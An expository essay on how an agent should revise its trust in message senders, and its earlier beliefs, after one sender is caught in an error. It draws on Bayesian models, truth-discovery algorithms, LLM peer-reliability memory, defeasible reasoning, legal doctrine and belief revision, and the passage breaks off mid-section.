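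Bovens and Hartmann's model avoids this spiral because its unreliable senders guess, and a guess is never evidence against what the sender reports. If the planner starts with the same false belief and r = 0.8, one accurate report raises its belief that the bridge is open from 0.10 to 0.50. But the report also cuts r to 0.44, even though it was true. If the scout looks again and sends a second accurate report, r rises to 0.62. That requires the planner to still be listening, and it may well have dismissed the scout after the first message.

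von Sydow and colleagues then simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 steps to see whether communication helps. The claim in question was always true. At first, agents that communicated and adjusted their trust moved towards the truth fastest. Communicating agents with fixed trust later caught up, and they visibly overtook the others when the sources were right 66% of the time. In some runs, the agents that adjusted trust had split into camps with opposite beliefs, each treating reports from the other as evidence for its own side. No agent had a motive to defend its opinion; the update rule was enough. The result concerns agents that never find out the truth, so it doesn't count against checking reports at the depot. It does suggest that the planner shouldn't mark a sender down merely for contradicting a belief that has little behind it.

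### When senders disagree with one another

Methods for *truth discovery* estimate the facts and the reliability of the sources together, usually without access to the correct answers. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) state the common principle that sources get more weight if they often provide true information, and that information is more likely to be selected as true if it comes from sources with more weight. In their example, three sources give birthplaces for six politicians. Two say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so majority voting gets it wrong. The third is more accurate about the other politicians, which gives it enough weight for its answer, Hawaii, to be selected.

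TruthFinder, from 2008, is a well-known algorithm of this type. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set it out as follows:

1. Give every source the same starting trust T, for example 0.8.
2. For each claimed value, add up −ln(1 − T) over the sources that claim it. A value gets a higher score if more sources, or more trusted ones, support it.
3. Add a share of the scores of similar values, so that two nearly identical answers support each other.
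4. Convert each score σ into a confidence, 1 / (1 + e^(−γσ)), where γ is a small number that dampens the effect of sources that aren't independent.
5. Set each source's trust to the average confidence of the values it claims.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the trust values barely change, then select the value with the highest confidence for each question.

Suppose one scout inspects four bridges and reports them correctly. A second scout gets all four wrong, and two others copy its list. With γ = 0.1 and no similarity between the answers, the wrong answers get a confidence of 0.62 in the first round and the correct ones get 0.54. These become the scouts' trust values. After the next round they are 0.57 and 0.52, so the algorithm still picks the wrong answer for every bridge. The only accurate scout has the lowest trust value, and more rounds can't correct this because the four lists are the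 algorithm's only evidence.

A method can identify most of the facts correctly and still trust the wrong source. Waguih and Berti-Équille give a small example with the employers of four researchers, in which one source is right about all four. TruthFinder selects only one correct employer and gives every source the same trust. DEPEN, which models dependence between sources, selects three correct employers but gives its highest trust to a source that was wrong about two of the three researchers it covered.

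A receiver can look for copying by checking for shared mistakes, since two sources that misspell a name the same way probably didn't do so independently. This works less well for reports on whether a bridge is open, because there is only one way to be wrong and independent scouts will sometimes make the same error. A record of who passed each message to whom would be better evidence. Without one, the planner can limit which disagreements count. Hunter's software, for example, can reduce trust in a sender for contradicting another sender only if the other was already more trusted by a set margin.

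### When a sender contradicts itself

If the scout reports that the bridge is open and then that it is closed, at least one message is false, unless the bridge changed in between. The planner can count this against the scout without knowing which message is wrong. A scout that looks twice, and is right with probability 0.95 each time, contradicts itself with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. A scout that guesses twice contradicts itself half the time. A contradiction therefore lowers r from 0.8 to 0.43, less than a confirmed error would, and leaves the planner with no net evidence about the bridge.

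Contradictions are hard to tell from corrections. In Singleton and Booth's model, a source that asserts both a claim and its opposite about the same case can't be an expert on it, regardless of the order of the reports. A scout that reports a bridge open and then says "I misread the sign, the bridge is closed" would no longer count as an expert on the bridge, even though it corrected its own mistake. The planner should at least check whether the later message mentions the earlier one. Consistency is also weak evidence of reliability, because a liar can keep repeating the same false report.

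### A reliability memory for groups of language models

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) applies outcome-based updating to a central language model that chooses between answers from several peer models. The central model often can't check the answers itself, so Σ-Mem keeps a separate record of which peers have been right, and on what kinds of question.

The system turns each question into a list of numbers, φ, of length one, so that similar questions point in similar directions. Every peer has a matrix M, which starts at zero. Once an external check has marked the peer's answer as right (c = +1) or wrong (c = −1), the system replaces M with

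γM + ηc·φφᵀ

where γ is slightly less than one, so that old evidence fades, and η sets the size of the step. For a new question φ, the peer's score is φᵀMφ. This works out as a sum of its past successes minus its failures, in which recent and similar questions count for more. A failure on fuel would thus barely affect a score on roads, provided the system places the two far apart.

Σ-Mem can use these scores directly to choose a peer or weight a vote. It can also use the matrices to adjust the central model's internal activations while that model judges whether to trust each answer. Another matrix records which peers tend to be right or wrong together. Before each update, the system subtracts the group's average result. If all the peers fail on the same question, the subtraction leaves zero and the update records no link between them, even though a receiver most needs to know about shared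 failures.

Feng and colleagues tested five central models from the Qwen family with three peers that specialised in mathematics, retrieval and code. In one test, they changed which peer was reliable. Under the strongest shift, the memory raised accuracy from 46% to 71% for the smallest central model and from 71% to 77% for the largest. When the history was evenly split between the old pattern and the new one, four of the five models scored two to four percentage points lower with the memory than without it. Feng and colleagues say that the memory accurately recorded an ambiguous history. That is fair, but a sender whose behaviour has just changed will produce an ambiguous history for a while.

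On six benchmarks outside the training subjects, voting weighted by the memory scores was right about 61% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple majority and 58% for always using the best single peer. The gains were modest and depended on external marking. Accuracy rose as Feng and colleagues increased the share of answers marked from 5% to 100%.

A group without an answer key might use the models' confidence to judge reliability. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a peer's credibility by comparing the probability the peer assigned to its own output with the receiving agent's confidence. This adds almost no overhead and improved the detection of wrong answers. The paper describes the signal as a heuristic, "not a truth detector", and a peer that is confidently wrong always gets a high score.

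### Error, incompetence, deceit and compromise

An estimate of how often the scout is wrong doesn't explain why it is wrong. Different causes produce different patterns of errors, which the planner can look for if it has kept the subject and date of each report.

| Cause | Where the false reports fall | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Rarely, on any subject and date | The sender corrects itself; the rate fits the known noise |
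| Incompetence on one subject | On that subject, from the start | Accuracy there is near chance but good elsewhere; the sender had no means of knowing |
| Deceit | Where a false belief benefits the sender, or where checks are unlikely | The sender acts on the truth while reporting the opposite |
| Compromise from a certain date | After that date, possibly on every subject | A change of credentials, software or operator |

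Deceit is the hardest kind of unreliability to establish from a sender's record. Hunter declines to treat an incorrect report as a lie. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), a comparison of twelve truth-discovery methods, describes SimpleLCA as defining trustworthiness by the probability that a source asserts the truth, and GuessLCA by the probability that it both knows and asserts the truth. The distinction is useful, but a single false report looks the same whether the sender was ignorant or lying. Being wrong more often than a guesser is better evidence of deceit, because missing the truth that consistently takes information, though a gauge wired backwards would show the same pattern. A careful liar can avoid this pattern by building a good record on reports that are easy to check, then lying once when it matters. The planner then needs evidence about motive or knowledge, such as a scout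 reporting that a bridge is open but taking the long way round itself.

Compromise is easy to miss if the planner keeps only totals. Say the scout sends 40 true reports and then, after someone takes over its radio, four false ones. The success count gives 41/46, or 0.89, which still looks excellent. Counting only from the takeover gives 1/6, or 0.17. A scout that errs one time in ten would produce four errors in a row about once in ten thousand attempts, so the run is a warning. Fading old evidence, as Σ-Mem does, makes the estimate react sooner, but it also means forgetting a good record that was honestly earned. It also doesn't show when the change happened, which the planner needs to know to decide which reports came from the real scout.

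A single dry depot doesn't show why the scout's report was wrong. The scout may have misread a gauge, had no view of the tanks, or wanted the convoy stranded, or someone else may have taken its radio. The planner can compare the depot's delivery log with the scout's older messages about fuel. If those messages were wrong for months while its road reports were accurate, the scout probably never could judge fuel stores. If everything it sent was accurate until last Tuesday, the planner should find out who has been using the radio since.

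## Why does one exposed error bear on earlier reports?

The planner may need hours to find out why the fuel report was wrong, and meanwhile the convoy is driving towards the river. So far it knows only that the tanks are dry. That lowers r, the chance that the scout looked this morning instead of guessing, from 0.80 to 0.29. The argument for applying this to the bridge has four steps:

1. The planner was 86% confident that the bridge was open because it put r at 0.80. It had no other evidence about the bridge.
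2. The 0.80 was an estimate of the scout as it was when it sent the bridge report.
3. The dry tanks show that this estimate was too high.
4. The planner should therefore recompute its belief about the bridge with the new r.

The planner's figure of 0.80 was reasonable in the morning. Step 4 relies on the principle that a belief should be as strong as the present evidence makes it, even if a different strength was reasonable earlier. Without that principle, an agent could keep any belief forever once it had a good reason to adopt it.

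With a = 0.95 and an even prior, the new figure is 0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.63. The full calculation covers four possibilities.

| Scout | Bridge | Before the depot | After the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked | Open | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Looked | Closed | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Guessed | Open | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Guessed | Closed | 0.10 | 0.36 |

To get the last column, the planner multiplies the "looked" rows by 0.05 and the "guessed" rows by 0.5, the chances that each kind of scout would get the fuel wrong, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The odds of an open bridge stay at 19 to 1 if the scout looked and 1 to 1 if it guessed. The planner has learned that the scout probably guessed, but nothing about the bridge itself.

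The figure of 0.86 already allowed for a one-in-five chance that the scout was guessing, but the exposed error raises that chance to about 71%. The calculation assumes that the scout either looked at both places or guessed about both, which is open to challenge.

### The same evidence in a different order

A forward-only planner lowers r to 0.29 for the scout's next message and leaves its confidence in the bridge report at 0.86. If the convoy had reached the depot an hour sooner, before the bridge report arrived, the planner would have used an r of 0.29 for that report, and its confidence in it would have been 0.63. The planner has the same two messages and the same dry tanks in both cases, but its confidence differs by 23 points.

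This violates the principle, stated in Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence*, that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not influence what it is reasonable to believe on the basis of that evidence. The principle needs some care because order is sometimes part of the evidence, as when a traffic light turns from red to green rather than from green to red. The order is not evidence here, because whether the bridge is open doesn't depend on when the convoy looked into a fuel tank.

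The mistake can also distort a choice. Suppose that after the depot check, the scout reports from the same patrol that the south bridge is open too. The forward-only planner gives the north bridge 0.86 and the south bridge 0.63, so it sends the convoy north. Its only reason to prefer the north bridge is that the message about it came first.

Order dependence also affects agents that adjust trust without access to the truth. Von Sydow and colleagues found that agents with fixed trust return to exactly their starting belief after one report for a claim and one against it, whereas agents that update trust in Olsson's model do not. For example, an agent with an even prior and an expected reliability of 0.67 ends at 0.632 if a scout reports "open, open, closed", but at 0.625 if the scout reports "open, closed, open". The difference is tiny after three messages, and it arises because the agent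 weighs each message by its trust at that moment and never reweighs earlier ones. An agent with fixed trust avoids the problem only because it never learns about the sender. A planner that recomputes from all its evidence can learn about the scout and still reach the same answer in either order.

### Losing support without gaining a counter-argument

Philosophers call reasoning *defeasible* if new information can force someone to withdraw the conclusion without giving up the premises. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of such information. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion false.

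In his example, you have seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white, which rebuts your conclusion. Then Simon, whom you regard as very reliable, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You still have no doubt that Herbert said this, and he may have been right by accident, but his word no longer gives you a reason to believe it.

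The planner is in a similar position. A driver who returned from the river and said the bridge was closed would be rebutting the scout's report, whereas the dry tanks undercut it. Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives a case even closer to the guessing scout. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. The pollster concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican, then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. (Fair coins would almost never produce 87%, but the point holds for any figure.) The coin flips make the poll useless, but they aren't evidence that Texans will vote some other way.

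Undercutting can therefore take a belief back to where it stood before the report, but no further. For the planner with an even prior, that limit is 0.5. After a flood, the planner might have started at 0.2. The scout's report would have raised this to 0.61, and the dry tanks would then have lowered it to 0.30. The planner would again think the bridge was probably closed, but only because of its prior.

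This assumes that an unreliable scout guesses. If unreliable scouts always lied, the planner's belief that the bridge was open would be 0.76 after the bridge report and fall to 0.16 once the depot's tanks were found dry. The report of "open" would then be evidence that the bridge was closed, but the planner would need grounds to suspect deceit before drawing that conclusion.

Two features of Pollock's account are useful for agents. Rebuttal works in both directions, so two conflicting reports about the bridge each count against the other. Undercutting works in only one direction, so Simon's remark discredits Herbert, but Herbert's claim about swans does not discredit Simon. Likewise, the scout's report that the bridge was open gives the planner no reason to doubt that the tanks were dry.

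Undercutting can also restore a belief. Once Simon has discredited Herbert's report, you can again conclude from the swans you have seen that all swans are white. Similarly, if the planner set aside an old map showing the bridge closed because of the scout's report, it should now reconsider the map, which it can't do if it deleted the map when the report arrived.

Sturgeon accepts that undercutting happens but disputes the usual explanation of it. On Pollock's account, roughly, learning about the coin flips defeats the poll by giving us a reason to deny that its result was due to how Texans will vote. But one can consistently deny that and still believe that 87% of them will vote Republican, so it isn't obvious why the denial should undermine the belief. The table above shows why it should, at least for a single scout. "Guessed" and "open" can both be true, and their joint probability is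 0.36. But "guessed" and "closed" have the same joint probability, so a guessed message gives the planner no reason to favor "open" over "closed".

### Why one number per claim is not enough

Suppose the planner keeps only two probabilities, 0.86 that the bridge is open and 0.80 that the scout looked. When the second drops to 0.29, the planner can't work out from these two numbers how to change the first. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that the problem lies in a standard rule for changing probabilities.

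The rule comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who designed it for evidence that falls short of certainty. Experience directly changes the probabilities of some set of possibilities B₁, B₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. The new probability of any other claim A is then

P_new(A) = P_old(A | B₁) · P_new(B₁) + P_old(A | B₂) · P_new(B₂) + …

where P_old(A | B₁) is the old probability of A if B₁ is true. The rule leaves these conditional probabilities as they were, a property called *rigidity*. As a result, if A was independent of every B before the update, it is still independent afterwards.

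Before the scout's message arrives, the planner assigns a probability of 0.5 to the bridge being open and 0.8 to the scout having looked. It treats the two as independent because whether the scout went on patrol has no effect on the bridge. After the message, the planner raises the probability that the bridge is open to 0.86 and applies Jeffrey's rule. The probability that the scout looked is then 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.80, the same as before. The table compares this result with that of a planner that weighed the message by its sender.

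| How the planner updated | Looked, open | Looked, closed | Guessed, open | Guessed, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the message and its sender | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| By Jeffrey's rule on "open" and "closed" | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

In both rows, the planner assigns probability 0.86 to the bridge being open and 0.80 to the scout having looked, so the two planners would give identical answers if asked about each claim separately. When the tanks turn out to be dry, the top-row planner lowers its probability that the bridge is open to 0.63. The bottom-row planner, which uses forward-only updating, stays at 0.86 and would do so even if it became certain that the scout had guessed.

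In Weisberg's own example, you see what looks like a red jellybean and then notice that the lights in the room look red-tinted. Whichever you notice first, you should end up no more confident that the jellybean is red than you were at the start. The problem is worse with ordinary conditioning, which makes the evidence certain. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, points out that a claim with probability 1 is independent of every other claim, so nothing you learn about the lighting can lower that probability. A planner that recorded "the bridge is open" as a fact would have the same problem.

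An obvious repair is to update on the claim that the jellybean *appears* red, and to let the lighting affect the inference from its appearance to its colour. Weisberg replies that this claim can also be undermined, for example if a neurology lab calls to say you are a poor judge of how things look to you. Miller agrees that the repair is complete only if claims about appearances can never be undermined. For messages, I think the repair is good enough in most cases. As with the success postulate, the planner's new information can be that the scout sent the report. Someone could have forged the message, but forgery is a much rarer problem than a scout guessing.

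Other philosophers defend Jeffrey's rule. Wagner (2011) replies in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities, one for which rigidity plainly fails, and that it allows later defeaters when applied to an appropriate set. For the planner, an appropriate set would be the four combinations in the table, whose probabilities it could set directly to the values in the top row. Miller makes the related point that the rule doesn't determine how experience fixes the first set of probabilities. The link between the bridge and the scout can enter there. By contrast, Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* accepts Weisberg's conclusion and proposes a different updating rule.

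The proposals differ on whether Jeffrey's rule is at fault, but none of them would let the planner get from 0.86 to 0.63 with only the two separate probabilities. The planner also needs something that connects them. For one bridge and one scout, a table of combinations is enough. With five scouts and twenty claims, a full table would have 2²⁵ entries, more than 33 million, so a larger system would have to record the connections more compactly.

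### When one error is weak evidence

A single wrong report is sometimes too little to justify reopening earlier ones. If guessing is a permanent trait and the scout has already made eight true reports, one error lowers r only to 0.94, and belief that the bridge is open only from 0.95 to 0.92. If the planner requires 0.9 before it sends a convoy across, it can keep the route.

But this argument supports a small revision, not forward-only updating, which applies the lower r to the scout's next message and the old r to the last one. If the error is too weak as evidence to change how the planner treats the earlier report about the bridge, it is also too weak to change how the planner treats the scout's report about the south bridge an hour later. A planner may still decide that small corrections aren't worth the computing time, but that decision should depend on how close the belief is to a point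 where the plan would change.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

A sender who is wrong about fuel may still be right about bridges. Courts have long addressed this problem with the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). A court that applied it strictly would disregard a witness's whole testimony after one falsehood. A planner that did the same would set r to zero and return the bridge to 0.5.

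Posner (2007), in *Kadia v. Gonzales*, calls the doctrine discredited. He was writing for a US federal appeals court about an asylum seeker from Cameroon whom an immigration judge had disbelieved because of inconsistencies in his evidence. Posner found that the immigration judge had failed to separate material lies from innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations. For example, the man had given the date of an arrest as 8 January in his testimony and as 28 January in his written statement, more than four years after the event. The immigration judge also suspected forgery because two documents contained the phrase "die heart supporter", but Posner found that "die heart" is a common variant of "diehard" in Cameroon. The court ordered a new hearing without deciding whether the man's story was true.

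Courts that keep the maxim generally limit it. In 1938, the Supreme Court of New Jersey confined it to witnesses who wilfully give false testimony about a material fact. In *Li v. Holder*, a federal appeals court allowed an immigration judge to use material inconsistencies about one claim to disbelieve a witness about another. But the Ninth Circuit's *Shouchen Yang v. Lynch* (2016) describes the maxim as "discretionary rather than mandatory", because a witness may lie about one thing and tell the truth about another. In that case, an appeals board had rejected a man's new affidavit about his religious conversion because an immigration judge had disbelieved his earlier testimony on another subject. The court held that only someone with the power to judge credibility could draw that conclusion, and the board had no such power at that stage.

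Jury instructions vary in the same way. The California decision *People v. Riel* (2000), which the legal research company Alexi excerpts, quotes an instruction that lets jurors reject all the testimony of a witness who deliberately lied, unless they think the rest is probably true given all the evidence. NMOneSource's *Witness willfully false may be disregarded* gives a similar instruction for New Mexico, followed by a note telling judges not to use it.

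These limits are reasons to reject the maxim, but they don't support forward-only updating. Cross-examination comes after the testimony it is meant to test, so a juror who updated only forwards would never use it to reassess that testimony. The courts distinguish falsehoods by how much they reveal about the witness, and a deliberate lie about something important reveals more than a wrong date. Similarly, if the scout never left camp, its reports on the fuel and the bridge are both guesses. If it went on patrol but couldn't see into the tanks, the fuel error reveals little about how well it judges bridges. A planner that keeps a separate r for roads might then re-evaluate the bridge report and leave the bridge at 0.86.

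### Changing as little as possible

AGM's idea of minimal change seems to count against re-evaluation. The bridge can be open even if the depot is dry, so a planner that also revises its belief about the bridge appears to change more than it has to.

Consistency between the two claims is too weak a test, though, because it leaves out what the planner believes about the scout. If the planner keeps its belief in the bridge at 0.86 after lowering r to 0.29, and still thinks a scout that looks is right 95% of the time, it must also think a scout that *guesses* is right 82% of the time. Nothing at the depot is evidence for this, and the planner's earlier belief about guessing is better supported than its belief about the bridge. Lowering the belief about the bridge to 0.63 is the more conservative revision, because it leaves both error rates alone and changes only the chance that the scout looked.

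Pollock holds that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. If a driver who crossed the bridge this morning also reported it open, and didn't get this from the scout, the planner should withdraw the scout's report but keep relying on the driver's.

### A scout that has only just become unreliable

A scout that guesses now may have been looking carefully when it reported on the bridge. This challenges the third step of the argument, because an error shows only that the estimate of the scout's reliability was too high at the time of the error. If the scout's camera broke between the two messages, the error is no reason to trust the bridge report less.

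Pollock argues that agents must presume that things tend to stay as they were, and that they can't learn this from experience alone, because recognising an object a second time already takes it for granted. The presumption is defeasible, so evidence of a change overrides it, and it applies most naturally over short intervals. The scout sent both messages on the same morning, so the planner can reasonably treat them alike until it finds some sign of a change. This would be less reasonable if the messages had been sent a year apart.

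The planner can also allow for uncertainty about whether the scout's condition during the fuel report was related to its condition during the bridge report. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the two were unrelated. Then r for the bridge report is halfway between 0.29 and 0.80, and belief that the bridge is open falls to 0.74 instead of 0.63. If the planner later learns that the bridge report came in at nine and the camera broke at ten, it should return that belief to 0.86.

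## Which earlier beliefs should change, and how far?

With one scout and one bridge, the planner had to recompute only one probability. By midday it may hold dozens of messages from several senders, and where they conflicted, it will have trusted one sender over another. If one of those senders later proves unreliable, some of those decisions should change. The planner needs a way to find them and a rule for how much to change each belief.

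### Replaying the messages in a new order

Konieczny, Perrotin and Pino Pérez, in *Belief Reconfiguration*, propose that an agent keep every message and rebuild its beliefs from them each time a new one arrives. The agent stores each message with its sender's name, and one of the senders is an oracle. In their motivating case, the ordinary senders are friends and the oracle is whatever the agent observes for itself. To rebuild its beliefs, the agent does the following:

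1. It scores each sender by comparing that sender's messages with everything the oracle has said.
2. It sorts the messages from the least reliable sender to the most reliable. Messages from one sender, or from senders with equal scores, stay in order of arrival.
3. It starts with no beliefs and revises by each message in turn.
4. It revises last by the oracle's messages, joined into one claim.

Ordinary iterated revision gives priority to the most recent message. This procedure keeps that rule but replays the messages in a different order, so that a reliable sender's message comes late even if it arrived first.

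### Two ways to score a sender

Konieczny and colleagues define eight scoring functions, all based on a measure d of how far two claims disagree. In the simplest version, d is 1 if the claims contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Let φₒ stand for everything the oracle has said. One function, δ₄, gives a sender with messages α₁ to αₖ the score

δ₄ = (1/k) · Σ (1 − d(αᵢ, φₒ))

which is the share of its messages that don't contradict the oracle. Another, δ₁, first joins all of the sender's messages into a single claim φₛ:

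δ₁ = 1 − d(φₛ, φₒ)

This is 1 if the joint claim is compatible with the oracle's and 0 if it isn't. If the sender's messages contradict each other, d counts as 2 and the score is −1.

Under both functions, a sender's score doesn't depend on what other senders said, and a sender that has contradicted the oracle ranks below one with a clean record. The functions differ in how they treat a sender that contradicts itself. Suppose the scout reports that the depot has fuel, then corrects itself and says the depot is dry, and the convoy finds it dry. The scout gets 1/2 under δ₄ but −1 under δ₁, because δ₁ always penalizes self-contradiction. A scout that stuck to its false report would get 0 under either function, so δ₁ ranks it above the scout that corrected itself.

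δ₄ has a different property, that a message compatible with the oracle never lowers its sender's score. δ₁ lacks it. Suppose the planner knows for certain that the north and south bridges aren't both open. The scout reports that the north bridge is open, and later that the south bridge is. Its δ₁ score drops from 1 to 0, although neither message alone contradicts what the planner knows, and the second may simply replace the first. Its δ₄ score stays at 1.

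The weakness of δ₄ is that it rewards volume. A scout with one false report can send fifty messages saying that the sky is blue and raise its score to 50/51, or 0.98. This can't happen under δ₁, which depends only on what a sender's messages jointly claim. Konieczny and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulative sender could build a reputation this way before lying, but reply that the sender can't predict what the oracle will reveal. That is less reassuring when the sender knows the convoy's route and can work out which of its claims the convoy will check first.

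### A belief that changes without new evidence about it

The paper's worked example has three senders and uses δ₄. The paper calls the facts a, b and c. Here, a means that the bridge is open, b that a ferry is running and c that the depot has fuel.

| Step | Message | What the agent believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sender 1: bridge open, no fuel | Bridge open, no fuel |
| 2 | Sender 2: bridge open, fuel | Bridge open, fuel |
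| 3 | Sender 1: ferry running | Bridge open, ferry running, fuel |
| 4 | Sender 3: bridge closed, no fuel | Bridge closed, ferry running, no fuel |
| 5 | Oracle: bridge open | Bridge open, ferry running, fuel |
| 6 | Sender 3: bridge open, ferry running | No change |
| 7 | Sender 2: fuel, ferry not running | Bridge open, ferry not running, fuel |
| 8 | Oracle: no fuel | Bridge open, ferry running, no fuel |

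Until step 5 no sender has a record of errors, so the latest message prevails. The oracle then contradicts sender 3, so sender 3's message moves to the front of the replay. This restores the belief about fuel, because sender 2's message from step 2 is now the latest on that subject from a sender with a clean record.

At step 8 the oracle mentions only fuel, but the agent's belief about the ferry changes too. Both of sender 2's messages claimed that there was fuel, so its score falls from 1 to 0, while sender 3 has 1/2 and sender 1 still has 1. The agent now replays sender 2's messages first, then sender 3's, then sender 1's. Later messages override earlier ones, so the agent now accepts sender 1's claim that the ferry was running.

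Sender 2's lower rank is one reason for this result, but the belief about the ferry would have changed even if sender 2 had kept its rank. The example's revision rule moves every state in which a message is true ahead of every state in which it is false. Sender 2 put "fuel" and "ferry not running" into one message, so once the oracle rules out fuel, that message is false in every remaining state and no longer supports the belief that the ferry isn't running.

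Splitting the message shows the effect of rank on its own. If sender 2 had sent the two claims separately, an agent that did not recompute the ranks would still believe after step 8 that the ferry wasn't running. An agent that did recompute them would give sender 2 a score of 1/3, below both of the others, and would believe that the ferry was running. Dividing messages into separate claims before storing them is therefore worthwhile. Konieczny and colleagues raise a similar worry about a variant that discards any message the oracle contradicts, since a long message may be wrong on only one point.

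However, as with a fixed ranking of informants, rank matters only where messages conflict. Only the scout has reported on the bridge, so its report is kept in full wherever it comes in the replay, and the method cannot represent the drop from 0.86 to 0.63. Konieczny and colleagues see an advantage in using only the order of the senders, because numerical weights are more arbitrary. That advantage exists only when several senders report on the same thing.

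### Bringing back rejected claims

The belief about fuel returned at step 5 because the agent had kept the message behind it. In *Belief revision*, Dragoni (1997) generalizes this by replacing the priority of new information with a *principle of recoverability*, which requires that anything the agent once believed be among its current beliefs whenever it is consistent with them. The agent stores everything it has received, including contradictions, in a background. It reasons from a base, which is a consistent part of the background that is as large as consistency allows.

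Suppose the planner believes that a convoy crossed at dawn and that the bridge is open if one did, so it has set aside an older message that the bridge is closed. It then learns that no convoy crossed. The older message no longer conflicts with anything in its belief base, so the planner accepts it again, although nobody has repeated it.

If the background offers several consistent selections, the agent needs to choose between them, and Dragoni uses the reliability of the senders. His example comes from a program that supports police inquiries. A defendant denies knowing a man called S. A witness says that the defendant was driving S's car, and the investigator adds a tentative rule that anyone who uses the car knows S. The program gives the defendant and the witness a reliability of 0.5 each and the investigator's rule 0.3. It assumes that a reliable source is never wrong, so the three can't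 all be reliable. The program removes that combination, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, and rescales the others. The defendant's reliability becomes

(0.5 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075) = 0.459

and the rule ends up at 0.243, too low for the program to include it in the base. The same happens to another rule, about a friend of the defendant who is S's cousin. Investigators then find a letter of recommendation from the defendant to S, which proves that they know each other. This lowers the defendant's reliability from 0.417 to 0.078. His denial leaves the base and both rules return, with a credibility of 0.871.

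This is an easy case of recovery, because both rules follow logically from the fact that the defendant knows S. Recoverability doesn't remove the defendant's other statement, that the cousin is his friend. That statement stays in the base because nothing contradicts it, even though its only source now has a reliability of 0.078. The replay also kept uncontradicted claims from a discredited sender, but Dragoni's program at least attaches the low figure to the claim, so an agent could decline to act on it.

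The arithmetic also penalizes contradictions heavily. The program gives verified observations a reliability of 0.9 rather than 1, and the defendant's denial lowers that figure slightly. If verified observations had a reliability of 1, a single contradiction with one would reduce any sender's reliability to zero.

Dragoni, Giorgini and Nissan (2001) apply recoverability to jury fact-finding, where they consider giving priority to incoming information a problem. A juror who gave it priority would side with whichever witness testified last.

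### Potential beliefs

*(Dis)Belief Change and Feed-Back loop* (Perrussel and Thévenin, 2004) shows what an agent loses if it doesn't keep the claims it rejects. In the paper's example, Paul tells Peter that John is a murderer, and Peter believes him. The police, whom Peter trusts more, tell Peter that if John is a murderer, there is evidence against John, and that Peter shouldn't believe there is any. So Peter drops his belief. When Paul repeats the accusation, Peter ignores it, because accepting it would commit him to believing the evidence exists.

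Suppose the police later prove unreliable. If Peter has discarded Paul's messages, he can't reconsider them unless Paul repeats them. Perrussel and Thévenin also developed a version of the model in which the agent keeps such claims as *potential beliefs*. The agent doesn't reason from them, but it reconsiders them whenever its current beliefs change and may reinstate them. In this version, Peter could believe Paul again after the police proved unreliable.

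In the example, the police told Peter not to believe there was evidence, but they didn't tell him there was none. Perrussel and Thévenin call the resulting attitude a *disbelief*, and an agent can disbelieve both a claim and its opposite. A planner with only the scout's undercut report could record that it disbelieves both the scout's claim about the bridge and the opposite claim.

Through the feedback in the paper's title, an agent tells others that it has changed a belief. Peter tells Paul that he rejected the accusation and names the police as his source. If Paul also ranks the police above the sources behind his own belief, he gives it up too. Agents that share reports could use this to warn others who relied on a discredited sender. But Perrussel and Thévenin chose not to let Paul pass the change on to anyone else, because the group's beliefs might never settle.

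### Changing the ranking itself

Peter's ranking of Paul and the police is given in advance, and so is the ranking of informants in the model with the restaurant, the gas station and the traveller. But a planner that has just found the tanks dry needs to change its ranking. Simari and Falappa (2001), in *Revision of informant plausibility in multi-agent system*, apply the tools of belief revision to the order of informants instead of to beliefs. Tamargo, García and colleagues (2014), in *On the revision of informant credibility orders*, develop this idea into a *credibility base*, which stores the agent's comparisons of its informants' credibility. They define four operations on it: adding a comparison, withdrawing one, revising so that the agent always accepts the new comparison, and revising so that the agent may reject it in favour of older ones.

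Revision is necessary because comparisons chain together. Suppose the planner ranks the dispatcher below a truck driver and the driver below the scout. After the depot, it concludes that the scout is less credible than the dispatcher. If it just adds this comparison, each of the three ranks below itself. Falappa and Simari, in *Consolidation of Plausiblity Relations in Multi-Agent Systems*, repair such a cycle by removing comparisons until none is left. The planner has three options:

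- If it drops "driver below scout", the order from least to most credible is scout, dispatcher, driver.
- If it drops "dispatcher below driver", the order is driver, scout, dispatcher.
- If it drops the new comparison, the scout keeps its place at the top.

One of Falappa and Simari's criteria is to keep as many comparisons as possible. This helps when cycles overlap. In one of their examples, seven comparisons form two cycles that share one comparison, and removing it breaks both. The criterion can't help the planner, because each option removes exactly one comparison. Their other criterion uses additional information about which comparisons are worst, and the planner has some. The dry tanks are evidence about the scout, not about how the driver compares with the dispatcher, so the planner should drop "driver below scout". It should also use the kind of revision that always accepts the new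 comparison, since it has verified the error.

Changing the ranking does not by itself update the planner's beliefs about the world. The planner still has to reprocess its stored messages using the new ranking, as in the replay, and find the plans that depend on them.

### Delete, demote, recheck or believe the opposite

For a claim that only the scout has made, the planner has four options. It can delete the claim and return to its prior of 0.5, demote the claim to 0.63 by recomputing its probability, have someone else recheck it, or believe the opposite.

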